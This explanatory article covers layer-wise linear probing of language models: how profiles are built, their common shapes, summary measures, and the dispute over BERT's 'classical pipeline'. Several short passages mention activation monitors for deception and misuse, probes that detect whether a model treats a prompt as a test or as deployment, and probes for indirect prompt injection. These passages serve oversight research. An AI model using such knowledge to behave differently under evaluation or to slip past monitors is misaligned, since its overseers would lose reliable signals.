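# Layer-wise probing profiles in language models and whether their shape comes from the model or the probe

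## What a layer-wise profile is and how it is measured

A layer-wise probing profile is a curve that shows how well a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover one property of a text from a language model's internal state at each layer. The property might be whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a statement is true. Researchers train a separate probe on each layer's activations (the numbers the model computes at that layer), leave the model unchanged, and plot the probes' scores against depth. Many interpret a rise in the curve as a sign that the model is computing the property at those layers.

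The method comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which applied it to image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed, almost never rising from one probed layer to the next.

The shape of a layer-wise profile might come from the model or from how the profile was measured. The difference matters for claims about how models are organised internally, such as "grammar comes early and meaning comes late", because these claims rest on where profiles rise and peak. It also matters for activation monitors, which are probes that run alongside a deployed model and flag things like deception or misuse. A monitor usually reads one layer, and engineers often use a profile to choose it.

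### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most common kind of model learns by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that virtually all modern language models use a neural-network design called the Transformer.

The model starts by looking up each token in a table and fetching its embedding, a vector of anything from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues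 (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At one token position it follows the rule

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where xₖ is the vector after block k, aₖ is what that block's attention layer adds and mₖ is what its MLP adds. (Real models also rescale the vector before each part reads it.) After 12 blocks the stream is the original embedding plus 24 additions. Information in the stream persists, Elhage and colleagues point out, unless a later layer actively deletes it. Neighbouring points on a profile therefore come from vectors that have a lot in common, and one should expect a fairly smooth curve before knowing anything about the property.

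Layer 0 is x₀, the embedding before any block has acted on it. Older models add a vector for the token's position at this stage, while most recent ones add position information later, inside attention (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Either way, x₀ contains no information about the neighbouring words, so the embedding table gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. A high score at layer 0 means that the property is largely predictable from the token's identity.

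Papers number layers differently, which can confuse comparisons between them. The software documented in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* returns one set of vectors for the embeddings and one for each layer, so a 12-block model yields 13 sets. Other papers, such as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), number the blocks from 0, so their "layer 0" vectors have already been through attention once.

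### Making one profile

Suppose a researcher wants to measure the profile of noun number, singular or plural, in a 12-block model. She collects 2,000 sentences such as "The keys in the drawer are old.", half with singular subject nouns and half with plural ones, and labels each subject noun as singular or plural. She sets 400 aside for testing.

She then runs every sentence through the model, with its weights frozen, and saves the embeddings and the residual stream after each block. Saving them is worth the disk space because fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, and running the model each time would be slow. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50 but could read stored activations for 6,000 images a second.

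The example sentence has eight tokens, counting the full stop, so it has eight vectors at every layer, but the probe needs a single input. The researcher can use the noun's vector, the last token's vector, or the average of all eight. For a linear probe, averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the scores. Averaging is common; *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses it, for example. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also tried a scheme that learns how much weight to give each token. They found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

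Probing a poorly chosen token position can flatten a profile. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on the last token distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts best at middle to late depth in five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, last-token probes worked only in the first few layers and were near chance after that, so the paper also reports an average over all tokens.

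Next comes the probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant,

s = w · x + b

and converts it into a probability that the noun is plural, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). It answers "plural" when s is above zero. Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that make the average of −log(probability of the correct label) as small as possible over the 1,600 training sentences. For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio used one weighted sum per class, softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's vector and softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one. The problem is convex, which means that the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

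If the residual stream has 768 coordinates, each probe has 769 adjustable numbers. The researcher fits all 13 probes from scratch. Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Like a thermometer, a probe does not change what it measures. But the probes differ from one another, and weights that work at layer 3 may be useless at layer 9, so each point on the curve comes from a different probe.

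The usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples (ones the probe did not train on) that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy on the training examples can be meaningless, because a linear probe with 769 adjustable numbers can perfectly separate almost any 769 of them, whatever their labels. Control tasks use arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Holding out sentences may not be enough, because if "keys" appears in both the training and held-out sentences, the probe can label it correctly by memorising that word. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses different words in each fold, and the researcher in the example should split her nouns the same way.

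Accuracy also has to be compared with chance, the score of a probe that gets no information. When the classes are equally common, chance is one divided by the number of classes, which *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses as its threshold. For noun number, that is 50%. If 70% of the nouns were singular, a probe that always answered "singular" would score 70%, and that would be the chance level. Studies of monitors often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5.

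Plotting the score at each layer gives the profile. The accuracies below are invented. They are for the same model, with the probe reading either the noun or the sentence's final full stop.

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the noun | 85% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 93% | 88% |
| Probe at the full stop | 50% | 58% | 74% | 87% | 91% | 88% | 81% |

At the noun, the curve starts high because "key" and "keys" have different embeddings and the embeddings of plural nouns tend to share some features. It then flattens out. With 400 test sentences, an accuracy of 96% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so there is little reason to prefer layer 6 to layer 4 or 8. At the full stop, the curve starts at exactly chance. A full stop has the same embedding in every sentence (leaving aside the position vectors of older models), so no probe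 can beat chance until attention has moved information about the noun's grammatical number to that position.

A profile can peak at layer 0, the embedding layer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) looks for signs in the activations that a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. For one Llama model, the best layer was layer 0, with an AUROC of 0.702. The paper attributes this result to vocabulary and does not claim that a probe could monitor that model.

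Anyone building a monitor has to use the curve to choose a layer. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a linear probe on one layer as the baseline approach. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) read one fixed layer from the middle of the model, and this work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. That layer scored best in cross-validation on the training data, although layer 30 scored higher in the paper's plotted comparison.

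Choosing the layer on the same test data used to report its score inflates that score. In *Character Information in Language Models*, the inflation averaged between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. This is small compared with a rise from 50% to 91%, but it is about the size of the differences that determine which layer on a plateau scores highest.

### The model-or-probe question

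To measure a layer-wise profile, a researcher chooses the examples, the token position, the type of probe and the score. A feature of the curve, such as a rise, a peak or a late fall, reflects the model if it persists under reasonable changes to these choices but moves or disappears when the model's computation changes. It reflects the measurement if it changes with these choices but not with the model.

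A layer-wise profile depends on which token's vector the probe reads. In the invented example, reading the full stop instead of the noun moves the peak from layer 6 to layer 8. Both curves could be accurate, because they describe different vectors inside the same model, so it would be a mistake to quote either layer as the one where the model handles noun number. Testing whether the model uses the property at either layer at all requires causal tests.

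Some measurement choices barely affect probe accuracy. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes for sentiment and spam on three models, then varied the numerical precision and the number of inputs processed together. Accuracy at the last token of the prompt never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, so rounding noise of this sort cannot explain a ten-point bend in a profile.

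The peak layer may also depend on the readout. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) probed 25 models on 13 datasets. Of the runs that averaged over tokens, 61.1% peaked early in the model, while 66.8% of those that read the CLS token, a special token that BERT-style models put at the start of the input to represent all of it, peaked late. The two groups of runs are not matched (among encoder models there were 191 evaluations with CLS and 96 with averaging), so some of the gap may come from the mix of models and tasks. Still, the gap is large enough that comparing peak layers across papers that pool tokens differently is risky.

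*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probed eight models at every layer for signs of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The procedure was the same for every model, but the peak fell at different depths. This variation probably comes mostly from the models, though the probes also differ somewhat, because a probe has more weights to fit when the model's residual stream is wider.

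Many curves reflect both the model and the probe. In the invented example, the climb at the full stop reflects the model, because the model has to move information about the noun's number to that position. The layer at which the curve passes 80% also depends on the probe and on how many sentences it was trained on. The late fall could come from either, because later blocks may remove the information or leave it in a form that is harder to decode with a linear probe.

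In their simplest experiment, Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, when the weights were random, probe error already fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers. This improvement can't be due to anything the network had learned. It depends on both the network and the probe, because the random layers transform the pixels in a way that helps a linear classifier but might not help a more flexible one.

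## The common shapes and what they have been taken to show

Most published profiles of language models have one of five shapes: a rise to a plateau, a hump, a decline, a flat line, or a sudden jump partway through the network. Researchers usually attribute the shape to what the model does at different depths, and some have drawn general conclusions from it.

One such claim is "concept depth", the idea that models pick up simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on every layer of nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using nine yes-or-no datasets about facts, emotions and reasoning. For statements about cities, accuracy rose sharply in the lower layers and then stayed close to perfect. For two reasoning datasets, the accuracy curve was bell-shaped and peaked in the middle layers. To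 compare curves, they marked each one's jumping point, the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times the previous layer's.

The conclusion is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues class a dataset as easy if probes do well on it in early or middle layers. They also measured difficulty separately, by testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions, but the two measures agree only loosely. The model got 70% right on StrategyQA, a reasoning dataset they class as complex, and 56% on CommonClaim, a set of factual claims they class as easy.

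### A rise to a plateau

Some properties become decodable within the first few layers and stay that way. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, trained linear probes to tell which of the "Big Five" traits each of 60 personality questionnaire statements measures. In all seven models (2 to 8 billion parameters), accuracy was high by about 20% of the way through the layers and stayed high to the last. Earlier studies had found that the personality a model is acting out is clearest in later layers. Harada and Hamada suggest that models recognise a trait early and produce behaviour that fits it late.

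The plateau may be partly due to the prompt, since the model was prompted to name the trait. The probe read the last token, where the model was about to answer, so one would expect the label to be available there in late layers. With only 60 statements, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small bumps on the plateau mean little.

Accuracy in the earliest layers matters as much as how far it rises. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to grade how demanding a question is. Probe accuracy was already well above chance (16.7%) in the earliest layers, which the paper attributes to wording, then rose with depth and levelled off. The paper concludes that cognitive level is a stable feature of the models' activations, but some of the accuracy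 at the plateau could still come from wording.

When probes are scored by their error, the same shape appears upside down. The probes in *How Much is Left?* (2026) predict how many more tokens Qwen3-4B will write when it answers a school maths problem. Their average error was high in early layers, fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The paper infers that the length information is mostly present by the middle layers. It also warns that where the information appears depends on the setup, since an earlier study had found layers 8 to 15 most informative.

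### A hump in the middle

The best-known claim about middle layers is that they are generally useful. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer as an embedding of a whole text and scored it on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), including classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

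Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but still hold the information that tasks need, while the last layer can become too specialised to the training objective. They link the hump to a dip in entropy, a measure of how spread out the activations are, in the middle layers. Their score is an average over many tasks, so it does not show where the model computes any single property.

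In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) collected 58 measures of English words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, and predicted each one separately from the activations of five encoders (models that read the whole text at once) and five decoders (which read from left to right). Their probe was ridge regression, a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights. For each measure, they computed R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts, and subtracted the R² it got when they shuffled the words' values.

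The last layer was never the best for any measure in any model. In decoders, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the final fifth of the network. The humps were often low, though. When the words appeared in sentences, scores stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the network. When the words appeared alone, the profiles varied more and peaked later.

Frequency and similar measures peaked earlier than emotional and sensory ones in most models, which resembles the much-disputed order of linguistic tasks in BERT. Tikhomirova and Wulff take the order of the peaks to be shared across models, but their exact location to be partly a product of method. Their figures support this, since in encoders 7% of the best layers fell in the final fifth of the network by the corrected score and 30% by plain R².

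Speech gives a much steeper hump. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma-4-12B, which turns each 40-millisecond slice of sound directly into a vector. It has no separate audio network, so any combining of information across slices happens in the 48 layers they probed. Using recordings of people reading English sentences, they trained linear probes on several properties, including the phone, or individual speech sound, which had 57 classes. They scored it by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averages over the classes and has a maximum of 1. The phone score rose from 0.04 at the embedding layer to 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48.

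| Property | Score | Peak | Peak layer | Layer 48 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | R² | 0.93 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Loudness | R² | 0.94 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Speaker identity | Accuracy | 99.7% | 6 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Voiced or unvoiced | Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Speaker's sex | Macro-F1 | 0.998 | 8 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| Phone | Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The baseline always guesses the most common class or the average value. Rahul and colleagues describe a broad progression from acoustic properties to speech sounds, after which the deep layers keep some coarse attributes and lose finer distinctions. They do not claim that the model uses any of these properties. Memorisation by the probe cannot explain the hump in the phone scores, because probes they trained on shuffled labels scored only about 0.015. Every layer from 8 to 11 came within 5% of the peak,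 so layer 11 is not special.

Some evidence also counts against a general hump. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran MTEB on every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved at first, stalled or fell at about 40–60% of depth, then recovered near the top. The best layers were usually among the last few. Rizwan and colleagues interpret the dip as a transition in which the model has suppressed a text's wording but not yet fully organised its meaning.

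One study found a peak and another, using the same benchmark, found a valley at roughly the same depth. They tested different models and mixes of tasks, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reading points inside every block. For language models, always using one particular reading point at 60% of depth captured 86% of the gain available from searching for the best layer and reading point each time. In all three studies the last layer was often a poor choice, but the evidence that the exact middle is best is much weaker.

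### A decline

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish idioms such as "bite the bullet" from ordinary sentences such as "the dog is outside". In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at layer 0, at 85%. It then fell, recovered somewhat in the middle layers, and was near chance at the last layer. With the same procedure, accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B rose to a plateau, with a maximum of 97.5% between layers 12 and 16. They conclude that models of equal size can organise linguistic information in fundamentally different ways, and suggest that Gemma's later layers encode the distinction in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

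That last step goes further than the data support. There were only 40 sentences, so 97.5% means one mistake. More importantly, the probe used only the 15 coordinates at each layer that contributed most to the variation between sentences, out of 1,152 in Gemma. An ordinary linear probe on the full vector might have found the distinction at the last layer too.

A decline is less surprising when the property is the token's identity, because the residual stream starts out as that token's embedding. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each input token from its own vector. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell towards the middle, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end. They therefore caution against describing depth as a smooth passage from wording to meaning.

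### A flat line

In Gemma-4-12B, the score for the speaker's sex was within 5% of its peak at every layer from 1 to 33. It must have dropped below that range at some later layer, but it was 0.998 at layer 48. Rahul and colleagues contrast this with speaker identity, which had almost vanished by layer 24, and infer that the model retains the coarse attribute while the finer one becomes less accessible. However, a score this close to the maximum cannot rise much, so the curve could stay flat even if the model made the attribute more prominent from layer to layer.

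Curves can also be flat below their ceiling. In the MTEB tests by Rizwan and colleagues, reranking scores (how well an embedding sorts candidate texts by relevance) barely changed with depth, while classification scores for the same models dipped and recovered. Since the layers were the same, the difference in shape must come from the tasks and how the benchmark scores them.

### A late jump

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, and recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt. For each answer, Rana averaged the vectors of the training questions to which the model had given that answer, then tested whether a new question's vector lay closest to the average for the answer the model gave. Comparing two such distances amounts to taking a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, so this readout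 is closely related to a linear probe.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions that passed the test rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other three models had similar one-layer jumps, and all four jumps fell between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. The personality labels had reached their plateau earlier, by 20% of the way through. Rana concludes that the answer arrives at the last token at the layer where the jump occurs, possibly because attention brings it there from earlier tokens, but did not test this explanation.

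The underlying change is more gradual than the jump in the curve. Rana also measured how tightly questions with the same answer cluster together, and this kept increasing for about ten layers after the jump. A score that records only which average is nearest can turn a modest shift in distances into a large step. The jump was also larger when the answers were countries, cities and languages (41 to 52 percentage points) than when they were sports (7 to 19).

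Some curves climb steeply in the later layers without a single jump. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), probes classified inputs by task. Their accuracy rose steadily through GPT-2, but in the larger GPT-2 Medium most of the improvement came in the second half of the layers, with a peak near 90%. The paper attributes this to GPT-2 Medium's greater depth and capacity.

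### Models of similar size can disagree

Jin and colleagues found that different models tended to give similar curves for the same dataset. However, the jump Rana found came 47% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. Rana used the same questions and readout for both models, so most of that difference probably comes from the models.

Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognise 16 categories of prompt. The categories became decodable in broadly the same order across the models, with spatial navigation and logical reasoning among the early ones. The models differed more in their late layers, where probe accuracy dropped for Mistral-7B. With only 215 prompts, Bouwens compares early, middle and late phases rather than relying on exact rankings, which changed considerably when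 the activations were scaled differently.

Even models with the same size and architecture can have differently shaped profiles. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed for sentiment in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over several steps. MDLM and SEDD both use the 12-layer, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design but have different training objectives. MDLM's accuracy rose from 80.9% at layer 0 to 84.7% at layer 8. SEDD's fell from 81.5% to 77.8% at layer 4, then recovered to 82.1% at layer 8. The paper suggests that SEDD's training first disrupts a distinction already present in the embeddings and then rebuilds it. The gaps are only a few percentage points.

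### Accounts that place the shape in the model

In the most detailed account, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that the network works in four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They based this partly on experiments in which they deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. Deleting the first layer severely damaged performance, but deleting a middle layer did much less harm. They stress that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may go through them differently.

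In detokenization, the model gathers local context and joins fragments into meaningful units. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model received as "Libert" and "arian". If this account is right, a property that depends on neighbouring tokens should be hard to decode at layer 0 and become much easier to decode over the first few layers. Lad and colleagues found that attention is most local in early layers, which fits this account. A property that depends only on nearby words but can't be decoded until late layers would count against it.

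An early rise alone is weak evidence that the early layers compute the property. In Gemma-4-12B, the R² for pitch rose from −0.02 at layer 0 to 0.93 at layer 4, but a 40-millisecond slice of a voice usually already contains several cycles of its pitch. The early layers may mostly have put that information into a form a linear probe can read.

In the feature-engineering stage, the model builds more abstract features from the context it has gathered. Lad and colleagues expect probe accuracy to rise substantially in this stage, while the model makes little progress towards its next-token prediction. Accuracy for abstract properties should therefore peak later than for surface ones, with much of the improvement in the first half of the network. The order that Tikhomirova and Wulff found for word properties fits this account well, but the mid-depth valley fits poorly because scores for meaning-related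 tasks should be improving there. The early plateau for personality traits is also hard to explain, unless the questionnaire's vocabulary makes those labels less abstract than they sound.

The last two stages turn features into a prediction and remove what is no longer useful. If so, properties that help predict the next token should remain decodable or grow clearer in late layers, while other properties should become harder to decode. Rana's answers look like an example of useful properties, and the collapse of phone and speaker identity in Gemma-4-12B looks like the removal of properties that don't help. The speaker's sex is harder to place, since it is not obvious why predicting the next token would require it. But information in the residual stream persists by default, so a plateau needs no special explanation.

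The training objective should then determine what the late layers keep. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested this by training six-layer Transformers on three tasks, with the same data, architecture and starting weights. One model predicted the next token, another filled in masked tokens and the third translated. They measured how much a token's vector revealed about the token's identity by sorting the vectors into 10,000 clusters and calculating the mutual information between cluster and token (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other).

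Information about the input token decreased from layer to layer in the next-token model. It decreased much less in the translation model, which makes sense because the part of the model that produces the translation needs information about the source words. In the masked-token model, it decreased and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to reproduce the token. The next-token model also lost information about how a word fits grammatically with the words before it and gained information about how it fits with the words after it.

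This is good evidence that part of the profile's shape in late layers comes from the model, because the objective changed while the measurement stayed the same. It also implies that late layers in a next-token model should lose properties of the current word and gain properties of the next one, while those in a masked-token model should recover the current word. The difference between MDLM and SEDD suggests that objectives can also affect early layers, which late specialisation does not explain.

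Skean and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the mid-depth hump comes from autoregressive (next-item) training. Their main evidence is from vision models tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, but kept rising to the last layer in four models trained with other objectives.

Autoregressive training can't fully explain the hump, because some models trained without it have one too. Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT, which learned by filling in masked words. Odonnat and colleagues found the same in non-autoregressive vision models probed on Quickdraw, a dataset of simple drawings. When they tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best layer moved earlier as they corrupted the images more heavily. Autoregressive training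 may encourage a hump, but the choice of probing data can also produce one.

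## How a curve is reduced to one layer, and the dispute over BERT's pipeline

Papers that compare many profiles usually reduce each one to a single layer number, since numbers are easier to rank than curves. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which used two such numbers to argue that BERT deals with grammar and meaning in the same order as older language software. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) reanalysed the results and found that one of the numbers followed that order closely while the other barely did.

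### Summaries of a single curve

Write Aₖ for the probe's score at layer k, in a model whose layers run from 0 to L. The peak layer is the one with the highest score:

peak layer = the k that maximises Aₖ

The onset layer is the first one where the score reaches a chosen threshold t:

onset layer = the smallest k with Aₖ ≥ t

The score-weighted centre of gravity is an average of the layer numbers in which each layer counts in proportion to its score:

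score-weighted centre = (Σ k·Aₖ) / (Σ Aₖ)

Suppose a probe for a two-class property scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 at layers 0 to 4 of a small model, and 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 at the same layers of a second model.

| Summary | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | 2, 3 or 4 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Onset layer, threshold 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Score-weighted centre | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Score-weighted centre after subtracting chance (0.5) | 2.85 | 1.15 |

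The property is undetectable in the first model's embedding and clear from layer 2 onwards, while in the second model it is clear from the start and then fades. The score-weighted centres are still only about half a layer apart, because a layer where the probe performs at chance gets a weight of 0.5. Subtracting chance from every score before computing the centres moves them much further apart.

Each curve also has a three-way tie for its peak, so the peak layer depends on how the software breaks ties. NumPy, a Python library many researchers use for such calculations, returns the first of several equal maxima, which would be layer 2 for the first model and layer 0 for the second. A program that returned the last would give layer 4 for the first model and layer 2 for the second.

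The problem with the raw score-weighted centre gets no better in deeper models. If accuracy on a two-class property stays between 50% and 100%, the centre must fall between about 41% and 59% of the way through a deep network, whatever the curve's shape. The upper limit comes from a curve that stays at 50% until 59% of depth and then jumps to 100%. A later jump moves the centre back towards the middle.

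*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* used the raw version to summarise probes for relations such as synonymy. The centre was near the middle of the network for every relation in all three models, while the peak layers varied in no consistent order. The paper concludes that most of the signal is in the middle layers. But a flat curve also has its centre in the middle, and some of these curves were nearly flat. For synonymy in Llama 3.1, average accuracy across the layers was 72% and peak accuracy was 74%.

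The onset layer depends on the threshold. In the first model above, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.55 moves the onset from layer 2 to layer 1, and raising it to 0.95 leaves no onset. Noise can also push a probe over a low threshold. With 400 test examples, a probe that guesses between two equally common classes will score 55% or more about one time in 40. If the probes at ten layers are all guessing, the chance that at least one scores that high is roughly one in five, or less if their errors are correlated. The jumping point that Jin and colleagues used, a rise of at least 10% over the previous layer, avoids a fixed threshold but misses any curve that climbs slowly.

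### The two measures behind the pipeline claim

Tenney and colleagues argued that probing one layer at a time can mislead, because the information about a word may be spread over several layers. They let their probes combine layers instead. The first measure gives the probe a weighted sum of a token's vectors from every layer:

h = γ·(α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α_L x_L)

The mixing weights α are positive and add up to one, and γ sets the overall scale. Training chooses them together with the rest of the probe. The mixing-weight centre of gravity is then

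mixing-weight centre = Σ k·αₖ

A high value means that the probe relied mostly on late layers.

The second measure uses a series of probes. The first can read only layer 0, the next can combine layers 0 and 1, and so on up to a probe that can combine all of them. If Cₖ is the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to k, the gain from adding layer k is Δₖ = Cₖ − Cₖ₋₁. The expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

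expected layer = (Σ k·Δₖ) / (Σ Δₖ), with both sums starting at k = 1

Layer 0 is left out because it handles the cases that need no context. Suppose each of these probes in the five-layer example scores exactly as well as the best single layer it can read. The first model gains 0.1 at layer 1 and 0.3 at layer 2, so its expected layer is (0.1 + 0.6) / 0.4 = 1.75. The second model gains nothing after layer 0, so its expected layer is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

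Tenney and colleagues applied both measures to eight tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. The table lists the tasks in pipeline order, with examples based on the sentence "Maria gave the keys to her brother."

| Task | What the probe has to work out |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | "gave" is a past-tense verb |
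| Constituents | "the keys" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "keys" is the object of "gave" |
| Entities | "Maria" is a person |
| Semantic roles | Maria is the giver |
| Coreference | "her" refers to Maria |
| Semantic proto-roles | Maria acted on purpose |
| Relation classification | How two nouns are related, such as cause and effect |

In the 24-layer BERT-large, Tenney et al. (2019) found part-of-speech information earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. They reported this order for both measures of layer position, and the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base. They concluded that BERT represents the steps of the traditional pipeline in identifiable regions and in the expected sequence.

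Tenney and colleagues claimed that the pipeline order held on average, and they showed a sentence that departed from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early probes labelled "toronto" as a city. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, after the probes identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". The word's semantic role therefore helped settle its entity type, whereas in the pipeline entity types come first. Tenney and colleagues also called the work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

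The measures put the tasks in similar orders but at different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can get many cases right from shallow statistics and only the hard ones need later layers. At layer 0, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct. This explanation is plausible, but it means neither measure gives the layer where BERT handles a task.

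### What the reanalysis found

Niu and colleagues tested the pipeline claim by numbering the eight tasks from first to last and correlating that order with several summaries of the published results. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Summary of each task | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing-weight centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
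| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| How concentrated the gains are in a few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| How strongly the gains shrink with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

With eight tasks, a correlation of 0.319 could easily be chance. It is probably so low because of the last two tasks, proto-roles and relation classification. Tenney and colleagues found that the mixing weights for these tasks were close to uniform, so the probe did not rely strongly on late layers or any others. Perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have their centre at layer 12, in the middle of the range where the syntactic tasks' weights were concentrated.

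The expected layer follows the pipeline order very closely, but Niu and colleagues doubt that it measures depth. For every task, the largest gain came at one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came at the first. Tasks differ in how much improvement is left for later layers. If a task's gains were spread evenly over layers 1 to 24, its expected layer would be 12.5, well above that of a task with nearly all its gains at the start. A high expected layer can therefore mean that a task's gains come late or only that they are spread out. The third row of the table shows that tasks later in the pipeline have more evenly spread gains.

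Niu and colleagues describe the expected layer as "more of a layer torque", because a gain counts for more the further it is from the bottom. If adding layer 1 improves the score by 10 percentage points and adding layer 20 improves it by 1, the expected layer is (10 + 20) / 11, or about 2.7, even though ten elevenths of the improvement came at layer 1. Negative gains can put the expected layer below every layer in the average. Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop when they added the last one or two layers, which they attributed to overfitting. With gains of 10 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 23, and a loss of 2 points at layer 24, the expected layer would be 0.8.

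They also object that averaging layer numbers is a statistical mistake because the numbers are ordinal, meaning they give the order of layers but not the distance between them. This objection seems less serious. The blocks have the same architecture and each adds to the same residual stream, so "about a third of the way through" is meaningful. But there is no reason to assume that the step from layer 3 to layer 4 involves as much computation as the step from 19 to 20, so small differences between averages should not be given much weight.

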